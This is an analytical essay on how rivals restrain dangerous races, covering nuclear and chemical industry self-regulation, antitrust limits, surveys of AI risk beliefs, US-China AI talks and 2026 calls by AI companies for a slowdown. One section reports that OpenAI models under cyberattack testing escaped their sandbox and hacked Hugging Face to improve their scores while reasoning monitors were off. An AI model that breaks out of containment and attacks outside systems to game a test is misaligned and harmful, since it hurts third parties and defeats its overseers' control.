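A few cases can still disprove a general rule. The missile treaty refutes the claim that bitter rivals can never give up weapons they value, and the Soviet germ programme refutes the claim that a signed promise shows restraint. Neither case indicates how likely the next pair of rivals is to cooperate.

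## Rival firms: nuclear power operators and chemical makers

Rival states have no government above them, but companies answer to regulators, insurers and customers, who can all make carelessness expensive. In both the American nuclear power and chemical industries, a disaster at one company's plant hurt all the others, and each industry set up a programme to police itself. Nuclear operators created an organisation that inspects every plant. Chemical makers wrote a code and let each company report on itself, and the companies that signed it cut their pollution no faster than those that didn't.

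### Three Mile Island and the other utilities

In March 1979, part of a reactor core melted at the Three Mile Island power plant in Pennsylvania. Other companies suffered along with the plant's owner. *Creation of Institute of Nuclear Power Operations (INPO)* (Wallace, 2011), a set of slides by a former utility executive, lists 100 cancelled plants and 32 years without a new licence. Slower growth in electricity demand and high interest rates also ended many of those projects, but the accident damaged public trust in the whole industry.

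The Price-Anderson Act already tied the utilities together financially. It limits what an operator must pay after a nuclear accident, and if the damage exceeds that operator's insurance, all the others have to contribute. Devanney, a blogger on nuclear power, calls this a "suicide pact" and argues that the utilities understood it only after Three Mile Island.

Rees's 1994 book *Hostages of Each Other*, based on well over a hundred interviews, describes appalling safety practices before the accident. Industry officials recalled that each utility had behaved like an "island unto itself". After the accident, they recognised what Rees calls "a mutual internal threat, unsafe nuclear utilities". For these companies, restraint meant spending money on safety that they might otherwise have saved.

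A presidential commission urged the industry to set and police its own standards, and also recommended stricter government rules. In December 1979, the utilities founded the Institute of Nuclear Power Operations (INPO), a nonprofit that they fund and whose board consists mainly of their own chief executives.

### Inspections, grades and insurance

The National Commission on the BP Deepwater Horizon Oil Spill and Offshore Drilling described INPO's methods in 2011, when it considered the institute as a model for oil companies. At that time, 26 utilities ran 104 reactors at 66 sites, and INPO sent a team of about 20 people to inspect each site for two weeks every two years. Roughly a third of the team were permanent inspectors, a third were on loan from utilities for up to two years, and a third were employees of other utilities who joined for that one inspection. They watched people work, tested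 operators in simulators and looked at how managers dealt with problems. INPO discouraged box-ticking and did not write its reports as checklists.

INPO graded each site from 1, the best, to 5. Once a year, its president gathered the 26 chief executives in a private room and revealed every site's grade. An executive whose plant had received a 4 had to explain why on the spot. A 5 meant a shutdown, and no plant had received that grade since the late 1980s. About 40% of grades were 1s, and another 40 to 50% were 2s. At a larger dinner, INPO congratulated only the plants with a 1, an honor that a former chief nuclear officer compared to winning an Academy Award.

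INPO doesn't make the grades public, and it removes the site's name from the lessons it shares with all plants. A utility therefore has less reason to hide its faults from inspectors, though outsiders can't judge whether its grade is deserved.

The grades also affect what utilities pay for insurance. Most of this cover comes from Nuclear Electric Insurance Limited, which the utilities own together. Its staff can read the grades at INPO's office, and the insurer charges less for plants with the best grades. A utility that left INPO would have to show the insurer that it had equally good oversight, and would probably lose its cover, but none has left. In the simple race model, these premiums lower the payoff for cutting corners, because a careless utility pays more before any accident happens.

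The Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC), the federal agency that licenses reactors, backs up INPO's oversight with its own inspections and its power to close plants. INPO normally keeps its findings private but notifies the NRC of serious problems.

Philadelphia Electric's Peach Bottom plant in Pennsylvania tested the arrangement. From December 1984, INPO's inspectors reported widespread safety problems, including workers asleep on the job. INPO followed up with more inspections, meetings and critical letters, but the company's response did not satisfy it. INPO's concerns prompted the NRC to shut the plant. When Philadelphia Electric submitted a restart plan, a panel of industry experts assembled by INPO condemned it as seriously flawed, and in 1988 several top executives lost their jobs.

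Pressure from other utilities was evidently not enough until the regulator acted. But their criticism was harder to dismiss than a competitor's would have been. They could not take Philadelphia Electric's customers, so the company could not easily treat the criticism as an attempt to gain an advantage. A company leading a race might dismiss a warning from one that was behind for that reason.

### How much INPO can take credit for

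INPO's *Convention on Nuclear Safety Report* (2007) compares the industry's performance then with its performance in the early 1980s.

| | Early 1980s | 2007 |
|---|---|---|
| Electricity produced, as a share of the maximum possible | 63% | Above 91% |
| Automatic emergency shutdowns per plant each year | 6 | None at most plants |
| Workers' collective radiation dose | – | One-seventh of the earlier level |
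| Rate of industrial accidents | – | One-seventh of the earlier level |

According to the NRC's *Backgrounder on Improved Plant Safety Performance*, the average number of significant reactor events per year has been almost zero for more than 25 years. The improvement is large, but over the same period the NRC also placed at least two of its own inspectors at every site and required plants to report serious events immediately.

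Around half of the country's reactors also passed from utilities with regulated prices to independent power companies. Hausman (2014), in *Corporate Incentives and Nuclear Safety*, found that safety improved after these sales. Lei and Tsai (2019), in *Market deregulation and nuclear safety*, corrected problems in the data and methods of such studies and found much smaller and less significant effects. INPO's contribution is even harder to measure. Reactors that were sold can be compared with those that were not, but every utility joined INPO, so there are no non-members to compare with members.

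Utilities also had a selfish reason to follow INPO's advice. *A critical moment for the nuclear safety policeman* (Camacho, 2026) quotes an INPO executive who puts the cost of recovering from even a simple emergency shutdown at about $10 million. It also describes 1998 modelling at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology, which found that INPO's safety work led to fewer unexpected shutdowns and more time at full power. A utility would have wanted those results even if it cared nothing for the industry's reputation. Some of the improvement may therefore have come from companies learning to run their plants better, with the shared loss serving mainly to bring them together.

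INPO's inspections also missed problems. In 2002, workers at the Davis-Besse plant in Ohio discovered that acid had eaten deep into the lid of the reactor vessel. INPO, which had by then been inspecting American plants for about two decades, concluded that weaknesses in the plant's safety culture had contributed. The Union of Concerned Scientists, an advocacy group, has criticised some of INPO's inspections as too lenient and questioned whether an industry-funded organisation can be impartial.

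Peach Bottom is better evidence than the safety figures that INPO can change a company's behavior, because the steps from INPO's complaints to the shutdown and the dismissals are on record. But it is only one case, and the outcome depended on the NRC's power to close the plant.

### A code for chemical makers

In December 1984, gas leaked from a Union Carbide plant in Bhopal, India, and killed thousands of people. This and several other accidents damaged the reputation of the whole chemical industry. King and Lenox, in *Industry Self-Regulation Without Sanctions* (2000), report that the share of Americans with a favourable opinion of the industry fell from 30% in 1980 to 14% in 1990. Industry polls found that only people living within a few miles of a plant distinguished between chemical companies.

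Canadian companies launched a programme called Responsible Care in 1985. The main American trade association, the Chemical Manufacturers Association, adopted it in 1989 and required all of its members, about 180 companies, to take part. The programme had ten principles and six codes containing more than a hundred management practices, on matters such as preventing pollution and preparing for emergencies.

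The codes required companies to have programmes but set no standards for their results. One code called for continuing reductions in waste, for example, but set no minimum, so, as King and Lenox point out, a company could comply by using less paper in its offices. Each company assessed its own progress once a year. A board member of the association described its approach as a "velvet glove, but no iron fist". The association could expel members but had never expelled one for breaking the code.

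Companies can free-ride on such a programme by benefiting from what others spend while spending nothing themselves. Suppose ten equal companies share a reputation, and each can spend 10 on cleaner production, which raises the value of that reputation by 30 in total. A company that spends the money gets back only a tenth of the gain, or 3, so it does better to keep the 10. Yet if all ten spent it, each would gain 30 and end up 20 better off, which makes this a ten-player prisoner's dilemma. A company with half the industry's business would get back 15, so it would spend the 10 whatever the others did. For this reason, King and Lenox expected very large companies such as DuPont to support the programme even if others did nothing.

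Membership can also attract heavy polluters, because they gain more than clean companies do when membership makes the two look alike. Once they have joined, they feel less pressure to improve. Nash points out that trade associations have imposed environmental codes only in industries that the public distrusts or considers inherently unsafe. Those are also the industries where membership most helps a company hide a poor record.

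King and Lenox add that the chemical makers were protecting their reputation and cared about pollution only as far as it damaged that reputation. A trade association can protect its members by changing what people think of them, whereas fishermen who share a lake have to leave enough fish in it.

### Members and non-members

Responsible Care is easier to evaluate than INPO because many chemical companies never joined. King and Lenox used data from the Toxic Release Inventory, the EPA's public record of emissions, covering 3,606 facilities that belonged to about 1,500 companies from 1987 to 1996.

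They weighted 246 chemicals by danger, using the smallest spill of each that a company must legally report. That threshold is one pound for arsenic and 5,000 pounds for isopropyl alcohol, so a pound of arsenic counted 5,000 times as much. They then estimated each facility's yearly emissions from its size and its part of the industry, and measured how far its actual emissions were above or below that estimate.

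Members tended to be larger and better known than non-members. They also polluted more than expected for their size and type of business. From 1990 to 1996, they improved more slowly than non-members on this measure.

The evidence that Responsible Care slowed its members' progress is fairly weak. When King and Lenox compared each company only with itself over time, the difference was no longer statistically significant, though few companies joined or left, so this test had little data to draw on. Members may also have reported their emissions more fully, which would have made them look dirtier. King and Lenox are more confident that the programme didn't speed up its members' progress than that it slowed it down.

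Compared with the years before the programme began, non-members' annual rate of improvement rose by about 11 percentage points after 1989, while members' rose by only about 2. One possible explanation is that the programme drew public attention to the companies that hadn't joined.

The industry's emissions, weighted for toxicity, fell by nearly half over the whole period. That trend alone would have made Responsible Care look like a success. The usual case for INPO relies on the same kind of trend, and there are no non-members to compare its members with.

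### What outside certification changed

King and Lenox hoped that independent checks would solve the problem. When the Duke Chronicle's *Fuqua study finds pollution problems* (2002) reported on their research, the industry replied that it had already replaced the old codes with a modern management system and introduced outside verification for a new security programme. King later said in the Tuck School of Business' *The Promise and Peril of Industry Self-Regulation?* that, according to a federal government report, the study had directly helped improve Responsible Care. From 2005, every member had to obtain outside certification.

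Li, Khanna and Vidovic, in *The effects of third party certification on voluntary self-regulation of accidents*, tested whether certification made accidents rarer or less severe. They compared how members' accident records changed after 2005 with how non-members' changed, using data on 1,136 facilities from 1996 to 2010, and found no statistically significant effect. Vidovic, Delgado and Khanna (2019) studied emissions from 821 plants over the same years and also found no discernible effect on average.

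Accidents are rare, so a modest improvement could have gone unnoticed, but that explanation is less convincing for emissions, which plants report every year. More likely, the certifiers were checking management systems. A company can have all the right procedures, fully documented, and still pollute as much as before, so verification helps rivals only if it covers the conduct that causes the harm.

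### Why the nuclear programme was stronger

| | INPO | Responsible Care before 2005 |
|---|---|---|
| Members | 26 utilities | About 180 companies |
| Competition among members | Little at first, because utilities had regulated prices and their own territories | Many sold to the same customers |
| Who checked | INPO staff and people from other utilities | Each company checked itself |
| What a poor performer faced | Questions from other chief executives, higher premiums, possible loss of insurance | Gentle pressure and offers of help |
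| Regulator | Received warnings from INPO and could close a plant | Did not enforce the code |

The two programmes differed in all these ways at once, so comparing them can't establish which difference mattered most. Other evidence helps a little.

A lack of competition may have mattered more for starting INPO than for keeping it going. According to INPO, some utilities that began to compete for customers kept sharing safety information through the institute. They did not share cost and marketing data, and INPO's rules forbade them to use what they learned for commercial advantage.

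Offshore oil provides some evidence about regulators, because many of the same companies drill on both sides of the Atlantic. The oil spill commission found that from 2004 to 2009, deaths per hour worked were more than four times as high in American waters as in European ones. It attributed the gap to different safety cultures and regulatory systems. The American Petroleum Institute, the oil industry's trade association, wrote many of the American safety standards and also lobbied against stricter rules, whereas INPO does not lobby. One industry representative told the commission that the Institute's standards had come to reflect the "lowest common denominator".

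The role of sanctions is harder to assess. King and Lenox conclude that self-regulation probably needs explicit penalties from well-informed outsiders, and Rees described the NRC as a "regulatory gorilla in the closet". The laboratory groups that did best likewise combined penalties with rules they had agreed on themselves. But INPO has never had to suspend a member. Its power comes from the threat of suspension, which would make it hard for a utility to get insurance.

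That power is weaker over companies that haven't built a reactor yet. Camacho reports that of nine companies in a federal pilot programme for new reactors, only one had joined INPO's programme for reactor suppliers by April 2026. Some of the others said they might join. An adviser to one of them said it was too early to commit without knowing how the NRC would oversee very small reactors. The NRC was also planning to inspect existing plants less often, partly because the industry's own safety culture was so strong. If INPO works because a regulator backs it, fewer inspections could weaken that culture.

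### When a safety agreement looks like a cartel

American antitrust law forbids agreements between competitors that unreasonably restrain trade, so it may prevent companies from holding back together even when they want to. Companies can usually exchange accident reports or inspect each other's plants and still compete as before. But if they agree to delay a product or produce less of it, as a cartel does for profit, they give up decisions they would otherwise make separately, and their customers may pay more.

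In 2000, the two federal agencies that enforce antitrust law issued guidelines on collaborations between competitors. Mondaq's *DOJ and FTC seek public input for guidance on business collaborations* explains that the agencies weighed the benefits for competition against the harm, and were more likely to object if an agreement limited the companies' freedom to make their own decisions. They generally left a collaboration alone if its participants together held no more than 20% of the market. This was little help to companies facing a shared danger, because an agreement to hold back works best when nearly all of them join.

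The agencies withdrew these guidelines in December 2024 and in February 2026 asked for public comments on new ones, according to DLA Piper's *DOJ and FTC seek public input on new competitor collaboration guidelines* (2026). The agencies were still working on the new guidelines in July, when the U.S. Chamber of Commerce's *The Prompt* (2026) asked antitrust experts what the update should cover.

Safety is not a complete defence under antitrust law. In *National Society of Professional Engineers v. United States* (1978), engineers argued that their ban on competitive bidding protected the public because competing on price would lead to dangerous work. The Supreme Court rejected the argument, holding that competitors can't justify such a ban by claiming that competition itself is harmful. Companies that want to agree on a slowdown because racing is dangerous would be making a similar argument.

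Antitrust law also discourages the penalties that might make self-regulation work. King and Lenox cite antitrust rules as one reason the chemical association had so little control over its members. The oil spill commission found that oil executives would need assurances before they created anything like INPO, and the Oil & Gas Journal's *The spill report* noted that regulated utilities face less antitrust risk. A utility with its own territory has few competitors to form a cartel with.

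Regulators have good reason to be suspicious, because restraint can be profitable. DuPont expected higher margins once governments had banned its old refrigerants. In AI, customers have already sued four companies over an alleged agreement to slow down. Hanley and Rao (2026) call the industry's request for an antitrust exemption a "ruse" in *How to Govern the Pacing of the AI Frontier*. Miller argues in *4 Paths To AI Safety Coordination Amid Antitrust Debate* that existing law already leaves AI companies more room for joint safety work than the debate suggests. In November, the U.S. Chamber of Commerce asked antitrust experts in *AI & Antitrust* (2026) whether the law should treat an agreed slowdown as ordinary safety cooperation or give it special protection.

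Competitors can generally lobby together for a government rule without breaking antitrust law, even if the rule would restrict all of them. A company willing to slow down only if its rivals do can therefore ask for a law that binds everyone. It then has to rely on the government to write a good rule and enforce it, but it no longer has to trust its competitors or risk being sued for agreeing with them.

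## What rival AI developers and governments believe about the danger

A company will ask for a law that binds everyone only if it believes the danger is real, and a government is unlikely to pass one unless it believes so too. Surveys give a rough picture of what AI experts, forecasters and the public believe, but the people who decide whether to race are mostly executives and officials, and outsiders have to infer their beliefs from what they say and do.

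### Experts, forecasters and the public

The Forecasting Research Institute regularly surveys AI experts, members of the public and "superforecasters", people with a record of unusually accurate predictions. Its *Forecasting Major Risks from AI* includes its latest questions on catastrophe, which it asked between 19 May and 10 June 2026. The institute defined a catastrophe as one that kills more than a tenth of the world's population within five years. It asked for estimates under slow progress, where AI is still only a capable assistant in 2030, and under rapid progress, where AI matches or surpasses the best humans at both mental and physical tasks. The table shows the median expert's probability that AI causes such a catastrophe.

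| | Slow progress | Rapid progress |
|---|---|---|
| By 2030 | 0.08% | 1% |
| By 2050 | 1% | 5% |
| By 2100 | 2% | 10% |

The restraint condition depends on how much danger a racer adds, so the difference between the columns matters more than either column alone. By 2100 that difference is 8 percentage points. If one racer's decision turned slow progress into rapid progress and so added all 8 points, holding back would be worthwhile if the loss was at least 12.5 times the gain from racing alone. But one racer probably can't make that much difference, and the two futures may also differ in ways unrelated to racing.

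In their written reasons, optimists and pessimists agreed that faster progress is more dangerous because it leaves less time to adapt. They disagreed about whether a disaster would ever become so large. Some expected smaller disasters to lead to protective rules first. There is reason to doubt this, because laboratory groups that suffered small losses along the way avoided the final disaster no more often than other groups.

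Most of the experts and superforecasters expect a smaller disaster. The median expert gave a 62% chance that by the end of 2050 AI would cause an event with at least 50 deaths or $100 billion in damage, and the median superforecaster gave 70%. The median member of the public gave 35%.

In the best-known survey of AI researchers, the research group AI Impacts asked them in 2023 how likely AI progress was to lead to "human extinction or similarly permanent and severe disempowerment" of humanity. *Views on AI Existential Risk Before and After a Public Event* (Kestin and Soares, 2026) reports that the median of 1,321 answers was 5%, while the mean was 16.2% because a minority gave very large estimates. *Will Humanity Be Rendered Obsolete by AI?* (2025) reports that between 37.8% and 51.4% of the researchers saw at least a 10% chance of an outcome as bad as extinction. AI Impacts repeated the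 survey in 2024, but its methods *FAQ* lists those results as still to come.

These figures predate several generations of AI models, and people who worry about AI may have been more willing to answer. Estimates of very small probabilities also depend heavily on how the question is worded. In one comparison, the public's median estimate of an existential risk was 5% when the question asked for a percentage, and about 1 in 15 million when it asked for odds and gave different examples. A survey can therefore show that many experts take the danger seriously, but it can't provide a reliable number for a model of a race.

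Americans are more united about the pace of AI. *Americans and AI 2026* (Gottfried, Bishop and colleagues, 2026) reports a Pew Research Center survey from February 2026, which asked 5,119 US adults whether AI is advancing too quickly, too slowly or at about the right pace.

| Pace of AI | Share of US adults |
|---|---|
| Too quickly | 63% |
| About right | 19% |
| Too slowly | 2% |
| Not sure | 16% |

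Forty percent of respondents expected AI's effect on society over the next 20 years to be negative, and 16% expected it to be positive. A May poll by The Economist and YouGov found that 71% thought AI was moving too fast, according to Tech Newsday's *Majority of Americans say AI is moving too fast, poll finds* (2026).

Many people in these majorities may be worried about harms short of catastrophe. In Pew's survey, 71% thought AI would make their personal information less secure, and in the May poll many people worried about jobs and economic fairness. Voters who want AI to slow down for these reasons may still support a law that restrains every company. But 67% of the people Pew surveyed had little or no confidence that the US government could regulate AI effectively, so even voters who want restraint may doubt that a law would achieve it.

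### Whether argument changes minds

If rivals race because one of them underestimates the danger, the obvious remedy is to show that rival the evidence. The Forecasting Research Institute tested this in April and May 2023 through an adversarial collaboration, in which people who disagree work together to find out why. It brought together 11 people who were worried about AI, all experts in the field, and 11 sceptics, most of them superforecasters. *Belief updating in AI-risk debates* (Rosenberg, Karger and colleagues, 2025), a journal article, reports the results.

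The participants estimated the chance that AI would cause an existential catastrophe by 2100, meaning human extinction or a comparably permanent disaster.

| | Median at the start | Median at the end |
|---|---|---|
| Worried group | 25% | 20% |
| Sceptics | 0.10% | 0.12% |

Each group's median moved slightly towards the other's, but many participants said the arguments they had heard were not why they had changed. Misunderstanding doesn't seem to explain the gap, since the two groups could describe each other's views well.

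In the simple race model, racing alone gained a player 2 points. A player who thought that racing added a 20% chance of disaster would need a potential loss of 10 points to hold back, while one who put the added risk at 0.12% would need about 1,670. Human extinction might well be that bad, so a sceptic who accepts the arithmetic could still favour restraint. But someone who puts a risk at about one in 800 is likely to ignore it.

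The groups also looked for evidence that would change their minds. They proposed questions whose answers would be known by 2030, then estimated how each answer would affect their forecasts. One of the most useful was whether METR or a similar evaluator would find that an AI system could copy itself, acquire resources and avoid being shut down. Such a finding would worry the sceptics more, while the worried group would be reassured if there were none. The participants' estimates implied that the answer to one of their best questions would narrow the gap of 20 percentage points between the groups' forecasts by only about one point.

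Most of the disagreement was about what would happen after 2030, and about how much evidence such an extreme prediction needs. The two groups' forecasts for the next thousand years were much closer. The worried group gave a 40% chance that AI would cause extinction, a collapse in population or widespread misery, and the sceptics gave 30%. 80,000 Hours' *Why experts and forecasters disagree about AI risk* (2024) also highlights this result. A sceptic who expects the danger to come centuries from now has little reason to slow down this year, however bad it might be.

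The project followed a larger tournament in 2022, in which 169 experts and superforecasters earned rewards for accurate forecasts and persuasive arguments. The two groups also stayed far apart in that tournament. According to *Announcing “Forecasting Existential Risks”*, the median expert ended with a 6% chance of human extinction by 2100 from any cause, and the median superforecaster with 1%. By mid-2025, the answers to 38 of the tournament's short-term questions were known, and the Forecasting Research Institute's *Assessing Near-Term Accuracy in the Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament* found the two groups about equally accurate overall. Neither group's record is therefore a reason yet to trust its long-term forecasts over the other's.

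People who have thought less about the danger of AI are easier to persuade. In March 2026, Kestin and Soares surveyed 89 people before and after an event at Harvard. Soares, who leads the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, argued there that advanced AI could kill everyone, and Kestin, the moderator, raised counterarguments. The average estimate of the chance of extinction or severe disempowerment if companies went largely unimpeded rose from 50.5% to 56.9%. Of the 15 people who had heard only a little about the subject, nine raised their estimates and none lowered them. Of the ten who called themselves experts, none raised their estimates and two lowered them.

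The audience had chosen to come and was already very worried, the speaker was one of the researchers, and nobody checked whether the change lasted. The result is still consistent with the adversarial collaboration. The heads of AI companies and their advisers have probably heard the arguments many times, so another briefing is more likely to affect newly elected politicians than the executives those politicians want to regulate.

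### What Washington and Beijing have agreed

Chow (2026) reports in *Renewed US-China AI dialogue serves US security interests* that the American and Chinese governments agreed to start a new round of talks on AI safety at a summit in Beijing in May 2026. On 20 September, US Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent met Chinese Vice-Premier He Lifeng in New York and proposed that each country notify the other of AI incidents that threaten national security.

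President Xi Jinping visited Washington later that week. The two governments agreed to hold a regular dialogue on the risks and benefits of AI and to open a channel for reporting incidents. Stan (2026), in *US and China agree a super intelligence dialogue and incident channel*, points out that the White House didn't define an incident. An AI system that escaped its developer's control in a laboratory might count, or each government might prefer to keep it secret.

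The White House also announced that both leaders would call the technology "super intelligence" instead of artificial intelligence. Xinhua, China's state news agency, described the same agreement as a dialogue on "artificial intelligence" in *Urgent* (2026). The difference is trivial, but it suggests that American accounts of what China has accepted need checking against Chinese ones.

After Trump and Xi met in Shenzhen in November, Bessent announced that they had agreed to keep humans involved in military decisions that use AI. He first applied this to "any military decisions" and then to "major" operations, which is a much weaker promise (AsiaOne, *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says*, 2026). The Chinese account doesn't mention a military agreement, but it reports that Xi called for closer coordination against AI's security risks and said that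 AI must always remain under human control (Xiong, *Xi meets Trump, calling for continued efforts to steer China-U.S. relations*, 2026). Neither account describes a way to check what the other side does.

This promise limits how both governments use AI, but they could keep it and still develop AI as fast as they like. Each also has reason to keep humans in charge of its weapons whatever the other does, just as each superpower had its own reason to stop testing nuclear weapons in the atmosphere.

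The other measures resemble the hotline of 1963, which cost little and gave neither side an advantage. Before the Shenzhen summit, Bessent described plans to share methods for testing AI and to set up a direct channel for serious incidents, according to The Straits Times' *US and China should stay clear-eyed on AI cooperation and competition* (2026). He also expected the two countries to keep competing. Three days before the leaders met, the US Commerce Department tightened limits on China's access to advanced AI chips.

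### Whether China shares the alarm

One argument for racing is that China doesn't take the danger seriously and would carry on if America slowed down. President Trump made part of this argument on 24 September, hours before the White House talks, when he posted that he wanted to leave AI "exactly where it is" and that China's position was the same. Later that day, standing next to Trump, Xi said that both countries had a responsibility to keep AI under human control. Roytburg (2026) contrasts the two statements in *The U.S. and China are quietly talking AI guardrails* and notes that Trump's Treasury secretary had proposed an alert system the same week.

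Xi's language may not reflect much alarm. Roytburg observes that it closely echoed speeches at the UN Security Council the day before and let China present itself as the responsible power. China also wants the United States to loosen its chip controls, which would help Chinese companies build stronger models. A country that is behind loses less from a general slowdown than the leader, so China would have reason to talk about safety even if its leaders weren't worried. The "security risks" in official statements could also refer to cyberattacks or political unrest instead of a loss of control over AI.

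Chinese companies also release many of their best models openly, so that anyone can download and change them. This is poor evidence that China is indifferent to danger, because supporters of open release think it makes everyone safer. Clement Delangue, who runs the AI company Hugging Face, told the Security Council that closed American models had refused to help his team fight off a cyberattack, so the team used an open Chinese one. Someone who feared losing control of AI might still see open release as reckless, because nobody can recall a model once others have copied it.

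Chinese scientists have shown concern more directly. In March 2024, a group that included Andrew Yao, one of China's leading computer scientists, and the Western AI pioneers Yoshua Bengio and Geoffrey Hinton met in Beijing and called for international red lines to ensure that no AI system could copy or improve itself without explicit human approval. Two months later, the Chinese developer Zhipu AI signed the same voluntary safety commitments as OpenAI, Google and Anthropic.

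Xiao Qian of Tsinghua University in Beijing worries that, in a low-trust relationship, one side could mistake an AI malfunction for a deliberate strike and respond before anyone had established the cause. Xiao's *Beyond the AI Race* proposes joint exercises, exchanges on safety testing, and a channel for incidents whose cause is unclear. The two governments have since announced plans for the safety-testing exchanges and the incident channel.

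Scientists and one company don't speak for the Chinese government, and officials may let them express concern because it is good for China's image. But Xi has now called for human control of AI in person at two summits, and his government has agreed to report incidents. This is enough to reject the claim that Chinese leaders see no danger, but it doesn't show that they think the danger is large enough to justify slowing down.

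American views are just as hard to summarise, and a Chinese official could find support for almost any reading of them. Two days before Xi's visit to the White House, Trump told the UN that the United States rejected any "globalist scheme" to control AI. Michael Kratsios, his science and technology adviser, supports dialogue but insists it must not become global governance. The heads of Anthropic and OpenAI, by contrast, asked the Security Council for shared international rules.

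### Doubting the danger and doubting the rival

Two governments can agree about a danger and still race because neither expects the other to keep a bargain. Xiao considers this lack of trust the main obstacle to cooperation between the United States and China. *Despite trust deficit, US and China explore alert system for AI safety* (Lim and Kok, 2026) also reports that both governments recognise urgent risks but distrust each other, partly because of American accusations that China steals AI technology.

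Distrust of a rival and doubt about the danger need different remedies. In the race model, letting one side see the other's move first led to restraint only when both believed the danger was large. Inspections should therefore appeal to a government that believes the danger is large but distrusts its rival, and not to one that sees little danger. This makes a government's attitude to verification better evidence of what it believes than its speeches are, though it may also refuse inspectors because it fears spying, as the Soviet Union did.

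By this test, neither government has yet shown much alarm. The agreements they have announced contain warnings and exchanges but no inspections. Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, proposed at the Security Council that countries start with small agreements, such as a ban on using AI to make biological weapons, and then build systems to verify each other's commitments.

Both sides may also agree that AI is dangerous but fear different dangers. Bessent spoke of "dangerous" Chinese models that attackers use against computer systems, and concluded that American companies must stay ahead. Racing can look like protection to someone who mainly fears a rival's AI, or criminals who use it. Only a danger that comes from the race itself, such as losing control of a hastily built system, gives the leader a reason to slow down. An agreement on "AI risk" can hide this difference because the phrase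 covers both kinds of danger.

Talks intended to reduce distrust can also increase it. The former American officials Chow quotes favour dialogue partly because it gives Washington insight into China's advances and vulnerabilities. A Chinese official who read their comments would have a good reason to reveal less. In the race models, knowing how strong a rival is could also make a close race more dangerous. On the other side, Pakistan, a founding member of the AI organisation that China launched in July, warned the Security Council against using safety as an excuse to deny countries technology. Europeans had similar suspicions about American warnings on ozone.

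Even sincere statements are weak evidence of what people will do. In Pew's survey, about half of American adults used AI chatbots, though most thought the technology was advancing too quickly. Adults under 30 were the most likely to expect harm to society, and adults under 50 were about twice as likely as older people to use ChatGPT. One person giving up a chatbot would hardly slow AI down, so it isn't hypocritical to use one despite these concerns. A company or government can reason the same way when it thinks its own restraint would change little.

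The incident channel will give each government some evidence that doesn't depend on speeches. A government that reported a serious failure in its own AI would be accepting embarrassment, and the risk of telling its rival something useful, for the sake of the rival's safety. *Before the first AI crisis* (Kelly, Mishra and Murphy, 2026) argues that the two sides need a habit of talking before a crisis comes. Reporting minor failures would be a low-risk way to start one.

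## AI companies and the call for a slowdown in 2026

Between June and December 2026, the leading American AI companies publicly asked for ways to slow down together, and two of them slowed some of their own work. The companies also kept releasing stronger models. They published their reasons, so outsiders can compare what they said with what they did. But six months is too short to show whether a company will still hold back when that means losing the lead.

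### An offer with a condition

The episode began on 4 June with Anthropic's *When AI builds itself*, an essay by Marina Favaro and Jack Clark. They wrote that Claude models now produced more than 80% of the company's new code, and that AI systems might soon reach what they call full recursive self-improvement, in which they design and build their own successors. Rare flaws in today's models could then grow from one generation to the next until people lost control.

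In one test cited as evidence of faster progress, various models were asked what to do next at 129 moments when an Anthropic researcher had gone down a wrong path. The best model of April 2026 made a better choice than the researcher 64% of the time, compared with 51% for the best model of November 2025. These figures overstate how well the models compare with researchers, because the test included only moments when the researcher had made a mistake. At 127 moments when the researcher had chosen well, the models did better only about 20% of the time.

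Favaro and Clark wrote that Anthropic expected to slow down or pause if other developers near the frontier verifiably did the same. If Anthropic meant this offer, it is in a stag hunt, not the dilemma named in Axios' *AI labs face prisoner's dilemma as momentum grows for safety slowdown* (2026), because a company in a prisoner's dilemma would race even if its rivals had stopped. But Anthropic gave up nothing by making the offer. Nobody had a way to verify a pause, so Anthropic could be sure that no one would soon ask it to keep its word.

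Favaro and Clark acknowledge that training runs are easier to hide than missile silos, and that whoever continued in secret could take the lead. A credible pause would need rules on what starts it, what ends it and who decides, but they didn't propose any. They rejected stopping alone because it would mostly change which company was in front.

Anthropic had once promised something closer to that. According to Axios' *OpenAI slows release of Astra model citing cyber capabilities* (2026), it had committed to pausing the training of powerful models if it could no longer control them, but withdrew the commitment in February. Quartz reports that the company blamed a political climate that favoured national competitiveness over precaution. Both a player in a stag hunt and a company that simply wants to keep going have good reason to replace an unconditional promise with a conditional one.

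### The Hugging Face incident

In July, OpenAI was testing how well its models could carry out cyberattacks. The models got out of their isolated test environment, reached the internet and broke into the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and data. They were looking for ways to score better on the test, and nobody had told them to attack the company. On 21 July, OpenAI disclosed its part in the attack.

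OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026) calls the incident a "warning shot". It also describes ordinary carelessness. One team had noticed some of the agents' forbidden behaviour in late May, but the people who handled a related security problem in early July didn't grasp what it meant. OpenAI had systems that monitored its models' reasoning but wasn't running them on these tests. It later estimated that its current system would have raised an alarm more than a day before the agents got into Hugging Face.

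The incident was hard to hide because the victim was another company. *More than 1,200 AI workers across Anthropic, DeepMind, OpenAI, and Meta* (Nolan, 2026) reports that Hugging Face had detected the intrusion, contained it and reported it to the police before OpenAI connected it to its own tests. OpenAI could not give a false explanation and carry on, as the Soviet government did when it blamed contaminated meat for its anthrax leak.

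The incident did little damage and affected only two companies, so it was not yet a shared loss, but it made one easier to imagine. Similar but less severe incidents had happened elsewhere, including at Anthropic, which made it harder for OpenAI's rivals to treat the problem as OpenAI's alone.

A week after the disclosure, employees of the leading AI companies published *Pacing the Frontier* (2026), a statement that 1,386 people eventually signed. They asked the US government to support an international effort to develop tools for deliberately pacing automated AI development, but didn't ask anyone to slow down yet. Peter Wildeford of the AI Policy Network told Nolan that many signatories wanted only the option of a pause.

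Some signatories described the problem in terms familiar from game theory. Leo Gao of OpenAI wrote that no one was willing to stop unilaterally. John Schulman, chief scientist of Thinking Machines, signed because the statement would help establish "common knowledge" that the companies might need ways to coordinate. Before July, a worried researcher at one company could only guess how many people at the others shared that worry. Afterwards, anyone could read the signatories' names, which included the chief scientists of OpenAI and Meta and a co-founder of Google DeepMind.

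The statement is weaker evidence of what any company would do, because most signatories can't decide whether their employer trains a model, and the personal comments came with a note that they didn't represent the companies' views.

### OpenAI pauses

OpenAI acted first, slowing work on a new model, Astra, in early August because of how capable the model was at cyberattacks. Axios thought this might be the first time a leading developer had committed to slowing one of its own models for such a reason. Astra had played no part in the Hugging Face incident.

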